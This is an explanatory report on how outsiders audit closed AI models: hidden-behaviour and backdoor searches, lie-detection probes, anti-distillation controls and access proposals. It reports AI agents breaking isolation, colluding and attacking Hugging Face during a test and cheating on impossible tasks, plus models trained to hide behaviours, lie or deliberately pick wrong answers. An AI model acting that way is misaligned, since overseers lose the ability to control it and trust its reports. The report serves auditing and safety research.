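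One team's failure is weak evidence about the effect of access alone, because the teams also differed in skill and luck. But a replay with AI agents also suggests that access matters. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an investigator agent solved the game in 13 percent of attempts. The rate rose to 42 percent when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new game.

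Deeper access does not give auditors an advantage for every hidden behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours that it would not disclose, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

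With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The most effective addition raised this to 58 percent without using the target model's internals. A helper model wrote many varied openings, the target continued them as raw text, and the agent read the results. Without the helper, the same technique gave no improvement, partly because the agent never used it in two thirds of the runs where it could. Tools that read or altered the target's internals did worse on average than the technique with the helper, even where they improved the success rate. In some cases the agent failed to follow up a good clue from these tools, and in others it followed false leads from them.

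Success also depended on how often a behaviour appeared. Through ordinary chat, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it rarely discovered that another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. When the agent had that second model write users' messages, however, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training data. The agent then posed as such users and identified the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 runs on each of two versions of the model.

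This trick found the trigger without anyone guessing it, but it only works if the model reproduces its training data. Lamerton and Roger used a similar technique, in which the model writes both sides of a conversation, but it found nothing until the auditor could name the politician. In *AuditBench* too, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points on the models that were hardest to audit. These models had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and further training had penalized them for admitting to it.

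### Where automated search worked

Search by conversation also clearly succeeded in Anthropic's work from July 2025. To assess Claude 4, the company built a second agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, without being given a specific behaviour to look for. It found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. It also found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had implanted, including a tendency to enter a state that Anthropic calls "spiritual bliss".

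Petri had similar success in its first large run, when Anthropic used it to test 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions. The tests brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with human misuse.

These searches covered many situations and accepted any kind of worrying behaviour. That suits tendencies that appear in many kinds of conversation. It also produces a lot of material, and a person had to review the July 2025 agent's transcripts to decide which ones showed a real problem. Finding nothing would be much weaker evidence against a behaviour that requires a particular user with a particular cause.

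### Access, queries and computing capacity

Lamerton and Roger gave their auditors no access to the model's internals and varied what the auditors knew. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues varied what an auditor could see, how many queries they could make and how much computing capacity they had to analyse the results. The researchers wanted to know whether more of one resource could make up for less of another.

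Their simulated auditor was a probe, a small neural network that learned to carry out an audit from examples with known answers. At the lowest access level, it received only what the target model returned. Higher levels added the model's scores, then the numbers in its hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. The probe's size represented the auditor's computing capacity. Goyal and colleagues tested each combination of resources 64 times, with different random choices.

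The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The targets were 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs each. The probe received 4 to 100 queries and the target's responses to them.

More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor who has the outputs can learn little more about it from the internals.

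### Falsified answers

The second task was to catch a developer who cheats in an audit by reporting the model's response to a different input. When the probe was given only the final yes-or-no prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries.

In an audit of a model that screens loan applications, the developer could report an approval when the model had rejected the applicant. An approval is an ordinary answer, so the auditor could not recognise it as false without knowing what the model decided.

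Access to internals helped because it gave the auditor more to check against the input. Averaged over all query budgets and probe sizes, the AUROC rose by 0.08 with the model's raw score and by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first hidden layer, which is closest to the input, added 0.05. More queries also helped once the probe had access to internals, but going beyond about 100 query points per model added little.

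How much each access level helps an auditor depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In the main experiment, the developer chose a substitute input on which the model was about as confident as on the real one. In an earlier version, the developer took the most similar input with the opposite prediction. Such inputs lie close to the model's dividing line between yes and no, so their raw scores were near zero, and auditors could detect almost every falsified answer from the scores alone.

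The targets were again small classifiers with five inputs, so the gains may not be the same size for a language model. The probe also judged each answer separately. A real auditor could look for contradictions between answers to similar inputs, which might reveal some cheating even from predictions alone. Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as lower bounds because a better method could score higher with the same resources.

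### Lies on instruction

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe had to classify each reply as a lie or not. The replies came from an existing collection in which each model judges simple statements, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city, and is sometimes instructed to deceive the user. The probe's input did not include those instructions.

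The table gives the largest probe's average AUROC over the four models. An AUROC of 0.90 means that the probe scores a random lie higher than a random honest reply 90 percent of the time.

| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
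| The same, and five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

On average, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave slightly better results than 3,000 transcripts with none. The best results needed both many transcripts and a hidden layer. Deeper layers added little, and a probe 25 times as large improved the score by at most 0.035.

These averages combine results that differed widely between models. On Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave 0.88, far below the 0.98 from 100 transcripts with one layer. On Gemma, both gave 0.93. On Mistral, the 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers did better, with 0.88 against 0.85. An auditor of a closed model couldn't know in advance which of these cases applied. The scores without hidden layers also depend on log-probabilities, which GPT-6 Astra does not return, so 0.86 is the more relevant figure for such a model.

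The text-only scores underestimate how well an outsider could detect these lies. Every lie here is a wrong answer and every honest reply is a right one, so anyone who looked up the facts, such as whether Bishkek is a city, could tell which replies were lies. The probe could not look anything up, and it received the text as compressed word counts, without word order. Its results are more relevant to lies that an auditor can't check, such as a model's false claim about what it knows or intends.

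Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes on kinds of lie that were not in the training data. In these, a model denies knowing an answer after the user states a harmful purpose, deliberately picks a wrong option in the same situation, or misdescribes its own character. With full access and the maximum number of transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. When the lie was a deliberately wrong choice, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

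More data could make this worse. With full access, the average on new lies fell from 0.70 with 300 transcripts to 0.67 with 3,000. The hidden layers may contain traces of the instruction to deceive, and a probe that learns to recognise them fails when a model lies without such an instruction. On Llama, the drop was smallest for the lies about character, where the model's instructions sometimes also told it to lie.

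### Averages and rare triggers

A fairness audit and a search for a secret loyalty both work from a model's outputs, but they use queries very differently. Suppose a model approves 60 percent of applicants from one group and 50 percent from another. With 1,000 queries per group, the auditor can estimate the 10-percentage-point gap to within about 4 points, with 95 percent confidence. Every answer contributes to the estimate, so the auditor doesn't need to find any special input. Four times as many queries would halve the margin of error.

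With a rare trigger, almost every query returns a normal answer. Suppose a model misbehaves on one in a million random inputs. The formula for repeated tries gives the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n queries as 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. For a chance of 95 percent, the second term must fall to 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3.0 million queries

Three million queries of 500 tokens each would cost about 3,000 dollars at the illustrative price of 2 dollars per million tokens, which a regulator could afford. The auditor would also have to recognise the behaviour when it appeared. The queries would produce about three real cases, and a judge that wrongly flagged one normal answer in a thousand would add about 3,000 false alarms.

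Triggers can also be much rarer than one in a million. If a backdoor needs a phrase of five particular tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, a random string of five tokens matches it once in 10²⁵ tries. No query budget is large enough for that many tries, so the auditor needs a way to narrow the search.

Nearly all the difficulty in detecting the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained would lie in finding a conversation that meets its conditions. At a rate of 70 percent per suitable conversation, two such conversations would reveal the loyalty with a probability of 91 percent.

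A gradient-free search could do this faster than random sampling if near misses gave it some signal. They did in the model trained without refusals, which showed the behaviour for other politicians in up to 19 percent of conversations, mostly for those politically similar to its principal. An auditor could therefore have moved from one name to the next by following increases in the rate. The refusals in the other models' training removed most of this signal, so nearly every wrong guess would produce the same result.

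The remaining option is to test every plausible combination of principal and activating condition. Lamerton and Roger consider this prohibitively expensive even for a moderately broad list. Running 20 Petri audits on each combination of 200 principals and 50 conditions would take 200,000 audits. If each used 20,000 tokens of the target model, they would cost about 8,000 dollars at the same illustrative price, plus the cost of the auditing and judging models. A well-funded auditor could pay that, but the money would be wasted if the real principal were a company and the list contained only politicians.

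Inspecting the training data avoids the search. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random training conversations from each of the diluted datasets, without telling it about the loyalty. When the loyalty data made up 12.5 percent of the set, 5 of the 7 conversations rated most concerning came from it. When the share was about 3 percent, 1 of the 3 rated most concerning did. These counts are small, and an attacker could write data that looks harmless. Outsiders also don't normally see a closed model's training data.

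Another approach is to train the model a little further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a limited number of parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers can bring out hidden behaviours. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, and the training examples don't have to resemble the behaviour closely. The tests took place in controlled settings and did not compare the approach with other auditing methods. The approach also requires permission to fine-tune the model, which OpenAI is withdrawing from its customers.

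## Provider controls against mass querying in 2026

An audit can take from a few hundred to several million queries, and in 2026 providers made mass querying harder. Their main target was distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Distillers, auditors and prompt optimizers all send many similar requests through the same API, so a control aimed at distillers can also stop the other two.

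One form of distillation closely resembles the searches described earlier. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria so the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. GEPA also favors whatever scores better, but it changes a prompt rather than the student model's weights.

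AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil someone else's model without permission.

### The campaigns

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated about four fifths of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

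Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

The US government then made similar accusations. A White House memo in April, quoted in ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems*, alleged that Chinese campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. They were the three that Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on September 9 that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI,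 CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

The agencies' advisory contains some inconsistencies. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download. These slips are a reason to treat the finer details with caution, but they don't refute the main accusation, which Anthropic's own account supports for three of the six companies.

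OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes a campaign against OpenAI. The operators wanted the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from customers. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into stored conversations. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence.

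On those two days, the average user sent only four suspicious prompts, too few for a detector like the one from Chen and colleagues, which needs 50 earlier queries from the same account. To find a campaign spread this thinly, a provider has to compare accounts or recognise individual prompts.

### Telling distillers from researchers

Query count is a poor way to tell the two apart. The table combines research described earlier with reported campaigns, including one that Google reported against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

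| Activity | Queries |
|---|---|
| Identity check by Miao and colleagues | 250 |
| One GEPA search on Qwen3 8B | 1,839 to 7,051 runs |
| Campaign against OpenAI, July 24 and 25 | 16,000 |
| Campaign against Gemini | Over 100,000 |
| DeepSeek's campaign against Claude | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot's campaign against Claude | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax's campaign against Claude | Over 13 million |
| Extraction of Ada's output layer, with OpenAI's permission | Up to 20 million |

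Researchers sent the most queries, although each was only a few tokens long. Counting queries per account doesn't do much to identify abuse either. The fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's report averaged about 670 exchanges each, while a customer running one GEPA search from a single account sends at least 1,839.

Anthropic looks for patterns across requests and lists three signs of distillation: a massive volof requests in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is especially valuable for training a model. In its example, a prompt asking for expert data analysis looks harmless on its own but becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A fairness audit that sends thousands of nearly identical loan applications would show the first two signs but probably not the third. A GEPA search on coding problems could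 show all three.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, heavy use relative to the price of a subscription, and traffic on the scale of a large business. A research team that opens an account for a single audit and runs the audit at full speed would match at least the first of these signs.

### Limits on editing a conversation

One of Anthropic's controls limits how developers can reuse Claude's earlier reasoning. In an API conversation, the developer sends back the whole history with each new request, including the model's earlier reasoning in protected form. Anthropic's documentation page *Preserved thinking* explains that newer models can use a piece of that reasoning only if everything before it is unchanged, including the developer's instructions, the list of tools and all earlier messages.

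Suppose a conversation has three questions, and the model reasons about each one before answering. If the developer changes the second question, only the reasoning about the first stays valid. The API then either rejects the request or removes the invalid reasoning, whichever the developer has chosen.

The check applies by default to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. It can catch ordinary practices, such as updating the date in the instructions, adding a tool partway through a conversation or shortening old results to save space. Developers who only add to the end of a conversation don't have to change anything. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI has introduced a similar rule.

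An auditor might want to change a fact early in a conversation, keep the model's later reasoning and see whether the conclusion changes. The check rules this out on a new account, because Claude Fable 5.1 won't use that reasoning. The auditor can still start a new conversation with the changed fact, or go back to an earlier point and continue differently. Lamerton and Roger's comparison of politicians' names, for example, would still work in separate conversations.

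The rule also complicates replication. If two teams run the same code from accounts of different ages, the model may have access to its earlier reasoning for one team but not the other. Anthropic warns developers that code that runs without errors on an older account may still fail on a new one. Auditors can at least see the difference by turning on a setting Anthropic offers, which lists any reasoning the API has flagged or removed.

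### Classifiers, bans and identity checks

Anthropic also uses classifiers to look for distillation in its traffic. Even a classifier with a low rate of false alarms could flag researchers who send many requests. If it wrongly flagged one honest request in a thousand, the rate Chen and colleagues chose for their detector, and these errors were independent, an auditor who sent 5,000 requests would have a 99 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

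The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a classifier trained to recognise distillation will make most of its mistakes on traffic that resembles it. If audits make up one in 10,000 honest requests, a classifier that flagged every audit request and no other honest requests would have a false-alarm rate of only 0.01 percent. Researchers would need to know the false-alarm rate for their own kind of traffic.

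Bans can also hurt researchers more than proxy networks. A network with 20,000 accounts loses little when a provider closes one, and Anthropic says a new account takes its place. A research group with one account may have to abandon its study. OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over distillation, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), an automatically generated news brief.

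These bans may affect some researchers without their knowing it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that researchers have used unofficial resellers for many papers. If a reseller relies on a network of fraudulent accounts, its honest customers lose access when the provider shuts the network down.

Identity checks could separate researchers from distillers, but they also make access harder. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Researchers use the first two. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI strengthened its sign-up controls after the July campaign.

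### What the reported reductions measure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower", which is the same range.

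The figure leaves out tokens taken by distillers Anthropic hasn't noticed. It also covers only reasoning, and a distiller can still train a student on final answers. It doesn't measure how much worse the students have become. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that quantity is a crude measure of distillation's impact, because a stronger model's outputs sometimes make a student worse.

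OpenAI set out its defences on November 20 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. In its internal tests, the average success rate of attacks fell from 54.0 percent on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). O’Shei specifies that these attacks tried to extract reasoning from earlier prompts. For attacks targeting reasoning about the current request, DoNews reports a fall from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

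Holding attackers to a 0.2 percent success rate would be a weak defence against jailbreaks, because an attacker who needs only one success would have an even chance of getting it within about 350 independent tries. But a distiller needs many successes, and each piece of reasoning takes about two requests on average at a 54 percent success rate and 500 at 0.2 percent. The distiller would therefore have to send 270 times as many requests for the same amount of data, which would also make the campaign easier to notice.

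That calculation assumes that real attacks work no better than OpenAI's test attacks, but distillers can adapt, and the tests covered only the attacks OpenAI chose. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra, the model with the 54 percent rate, five weeks after it stopped the July campaign, so stopping it had not been enough to protect the reasoning of OpenAI's next leading model.

### The argument over hidden reasoning

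Anthropic defends these controls on safety grounds, saying that companies have released distilled models without safeguards that match their abilities, and that these models could help people cause serious harm in biology and cybersecurity. In its February report, the company also argued that distillation undermines US chip export controls because it lets Chinese companies obtain some of the abilities the controls are meant to keep from them.

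O'Shei describes an OpenAI experiment in which student models were trained on coding and defensive security tasks. Those that learned from exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries, even after both had some further reinforcement learning. This result supports showing customers summaries instead of the full reasoning, but it doesn't measure how much a distilled model would help an attacker. A provider would also have commercial reasons to hide reasoning that improves its competitors' models.

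O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it in order to follow what an AI agent is doing. He concedes that written reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. If the customer can't see the reasoning, the agent may run longer before anyone steps in. A summary may preserve some of this warning, but the customer can't check what it leaves out.

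In July, Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA, OpenAI et Anthropic font fuir les chercheurs* (2026) reported that security researchers were leaving US models for open ones, including Chinese models. They complained about safeguards against hacking, not distillation controls. But an auditor who wants to study a particular closed model can't switch.

### Altered answers

The second recommendation from the NSA, CISA and FBI could cause auditors more trouble than a ban. The agencies advise US companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, to make the data less useful to the distiller. An auditor who sends many similar queries may look like a distiller and could receive altered answers too. This is an inference from the similarity of their traffic, and it is unclear whether any auditor has received altered answers.

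It's also unclear how far providers follow the recommendation. In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". Altering answers would fit that description, but so would other measures, such as hiding the reasoning.

Suppose a model approves 90 percent of loan applicants from each of two groups. An auditor sends 1,000 applications from the first group. The provider then flags the account and starts reversing one answer in ten. For the second group, the auditor sees an approval rate of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, and would report a gap of 8 percentage points that doesn't exist. With samples of this size, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the gap would not look like chance.

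The auditor could avoid this false result by sending the two groups' applications in random order, so that the alterations affected both equally. But a real gap would then look smaller than it is. If the provider reverses a share f of the answers at random, an approval rate of p becomes:

observed rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

Reversing a fraction f of the answers in both groups multiplies the measured difference between them by 1 − 2f. With one answer in ten reversed, a real gap of 10 points would appear as 8.

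A provider might more subtly alter only the wording or the explanation, instead of reversing decisions. This would not change the approval rate, but it could affect the identity tests described earlier, many of which compare the text of answers. The genuine model might then fail a test, and the auditor could wrongly accuse the provider of substituting another model.

Refusals and error messages damage an audit less than altered answers do, because the auditor can count them and report how much data is missing. Altered answers are included in the results with the rest because the auditor doesn't notice them.

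An auditor can check for alterations by sending the same prompts from a heavily used account and a new one, then testing whether the two sets of answers come from the same distribution. Distillers can do this too, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies already use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. To work against these companies, an alteration would have to be subtle enough to pass their checks, and a small research team would then have little chance of noticing it. Using coordinated accounts could also make the auditor look more like a distiller.

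### Registered auditors

A provider could avoid many of these problems by verifying auditors' identities and exempting their accounts from the controls. Providers have given outsiders special permission before. OpenAI allowed Carlini and colleagues to extract parts of its models, and Anthropic gave government testers classifier scores that customers never see.

An exemption can undermine an audit of the provider itself, because a provider that knows which account is the auditor's can serve the genuine model only to that account, without having to recognise any test prompts. An auditor using an ordinary account is harder to single out but is still subject to the distillation controls.

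The auditor could run the same test from both a registered account and an ordinary one. If the answers differed, the provider would have to explain whether it had altered the ordinary customer's answers or given the auditor a better model. This would work only if the provider permitted the second account and did not know whose it was.

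## Rules and proposals for giving auditors deeper access

A registered account could exempt an auditor from the controls on mass querying, but the auditor would still see only the model's outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that this is too little for a rigorous audit. They want auditors to also have white-box access and what they call outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the results of the company's own tests.

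### The case against relying on outputs

An auditor can try only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. Queries can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With outputs alone, the auditor can only compare the answers the model gives to different sample users. If the auditor also has access to internals, they can try to train a classifier to tell from the numbers in the hidden layers whether the user is conservative or liberal. If that proved impossible, it would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics. A successful classifier would be less conclusive, since a model can recognise a user's politics without pandering to them.

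Outsiders also can't study the parts of a system separately. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and a filter catches 90 percent of the rest, so 1 percent get through. From outside, this looks the same as a system whose model refuses nothing and whose filter catches 99 percent. The second system would be far more dangerous if someone found a way around the filter.

A developer can cheat on questions it recognises, as it can on tests of model identity. Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't solve this, because its explanations often don't match how it made those decisions.

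Casper and colleagues regard many gradient-free attacks as inefficient substitutes for white-box ones, but they concede that evolutionary algorithms, local search and reinforcement learning compete well with gradient-based methods on language models. The two approaches also find different failures. Gradient searches often produce gibberish that no human tester would think of, while many gradient-free methods produce natural sentences. An auditor with deeper access can use both. The benefit of deeper access depends on the task. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, it helped much more with detecting lies than with measuring a fairness gap.

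*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum. It argues that outputs show how the system actually behaves, that the same test works on any kind of model, and that black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access. It does not settle when auditors need more, so it is compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues propose. Google took a stronger position in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union on the draft AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

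### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Companies' main objection to deeper access is the risk of leaks. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another, and that a malicious evaluator could use a model that hasn't had safety training to prepare a cyberattack. Attackers also target evaluators. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

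Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. The technical one is an interface that runs the auditor's analysis on the developer's servers and returns only the results. The developer has to choose those results carefully, because they can reveal the model's weights. If the interface shows that a neuron has an activation of 2 and contributes 0.6 to the next neuron, the auditor can divide 0.6 by 2 to get the weight between them, 0.3. Repeating this could recover a whole layer. Showing only the sum of all the contributions makes this harder, but with 4,096 connections, 4,096 sufficiently different inputs would give enough equations to solve for every weight. The researchers therefore suggest a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate.

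Auditors who need unrestricted access could work at the company's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Legal safeguards, such as confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, would come from financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. That comparison is reasonable, but auditors would add to the risk that employees already pose.

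Privacy is a concern because training data and conversation logs can contain personal information. Under one proposal, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the company then runs the finished tests on the real ones. The auditors never see the real records, but they have to trust the company to run the tests as agreed. Cryptographic proofs could reduce that need for trust, but Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

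### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues turn these ideas into three levels for testing dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text queries, versions from different stages of training, a version without refusals, written reasoning, filters on or off | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, design of the filters, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
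| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Tool configurations, sampling settings, methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom objective, direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of datasets, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

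A version of the model without refusals lets an evaluator test whether the model is capable of something it would normally refuse to do. If the ordinary model refuses 95 of 100 dangerous questions, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have answered those 95. An evaluator who can also switch off the filters can test the model and the filters separately.

Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide AL2 access today. AL3 is more experimental, since no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026. In practice, access could fall short even of AL1. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

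None of the levels specifies a number of queries, although Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits on commercial models can prevent statistically significant results. An evaluator with twenty business days, or about four weeks, would have to send about 74 queries a minute around the clock to reach the 3 million needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour. With only one week, the rate would be about 300 a minute.

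Deeper access can partly make up for a lack of time, since an evaluator with log-probabilities needs fewer samples. More information about the model does less to make up for a lack of access. Charnock and colleagues expect backdoors to remain very hard to find from the model's outputs, even if the evaluator has the full dataset.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also proposes levels, but they measure how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, which depends on more than access to the model. An auditor with full access to a model's gradients might still have to take the company's word that customers receive the same model, or that employees don't use a more dangerous one internally.

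At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

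They also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. A model update or a change in the surrounding software can make a correct finding misleading within days. Auditors would therefore combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring of the API. The cheap change-detection tests described earlier would suit this monitoring well.

### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows what access a leading company granted after a serious incident. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

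Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had agreed with the company on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test contributed to their behaviour.

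The team received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. But the team could not query the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers didn't have access to it either. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for any further data.

Without being able to query the model, the team could study what the agents had done but not what they would have done in other circumstances, which limited how fully it could answer OpenAI's own question. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its programs are impossible to exploit in the required way. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. With query access, they could have checked this directly by running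 the same model on solvable tasks to see whether it still cheated.

The team had more generous access to computing capacity. It used about $400,000 worth of free API credits, and OpenAI raised the team's rate limits. The credits were for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had supplied the other 5 percent or so of the attacking agents. The researchers had to rely on this model for much of their analysis, and it made errors that they did not catch for some time. They did not notice it lying but were not confident that they would have.

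The team was able to check whether its data were complete. For the first two visits, OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, it supplied 1,196 from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. The original plan was a single two-day visit, but the team made two more visits and substantially revised its report after each.

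OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the investigation's general scope and terms. The researchers stated that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked redaction covered information about how the main model was trained and used, which might have helped explain its behaviour.

The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach and the company's plans to prevent another. In July, METR had published a proposal for such investigations. Three topics in the proposal were missing from this investigation: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of the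 report on the forum LessWrong, objected in a comment to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

The terms of access varied widely across METR's work in 2026. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

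All these arrangements depended on a company's consent. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) points out that a regulator who arrives after an incident typically has only the model's inputs and outputs, and that no standard procedure exists for obtaining more from the provider. If the provider has updated the model since the incident, the regulator may be unable to reproduce the behaviour.

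### What the law requires

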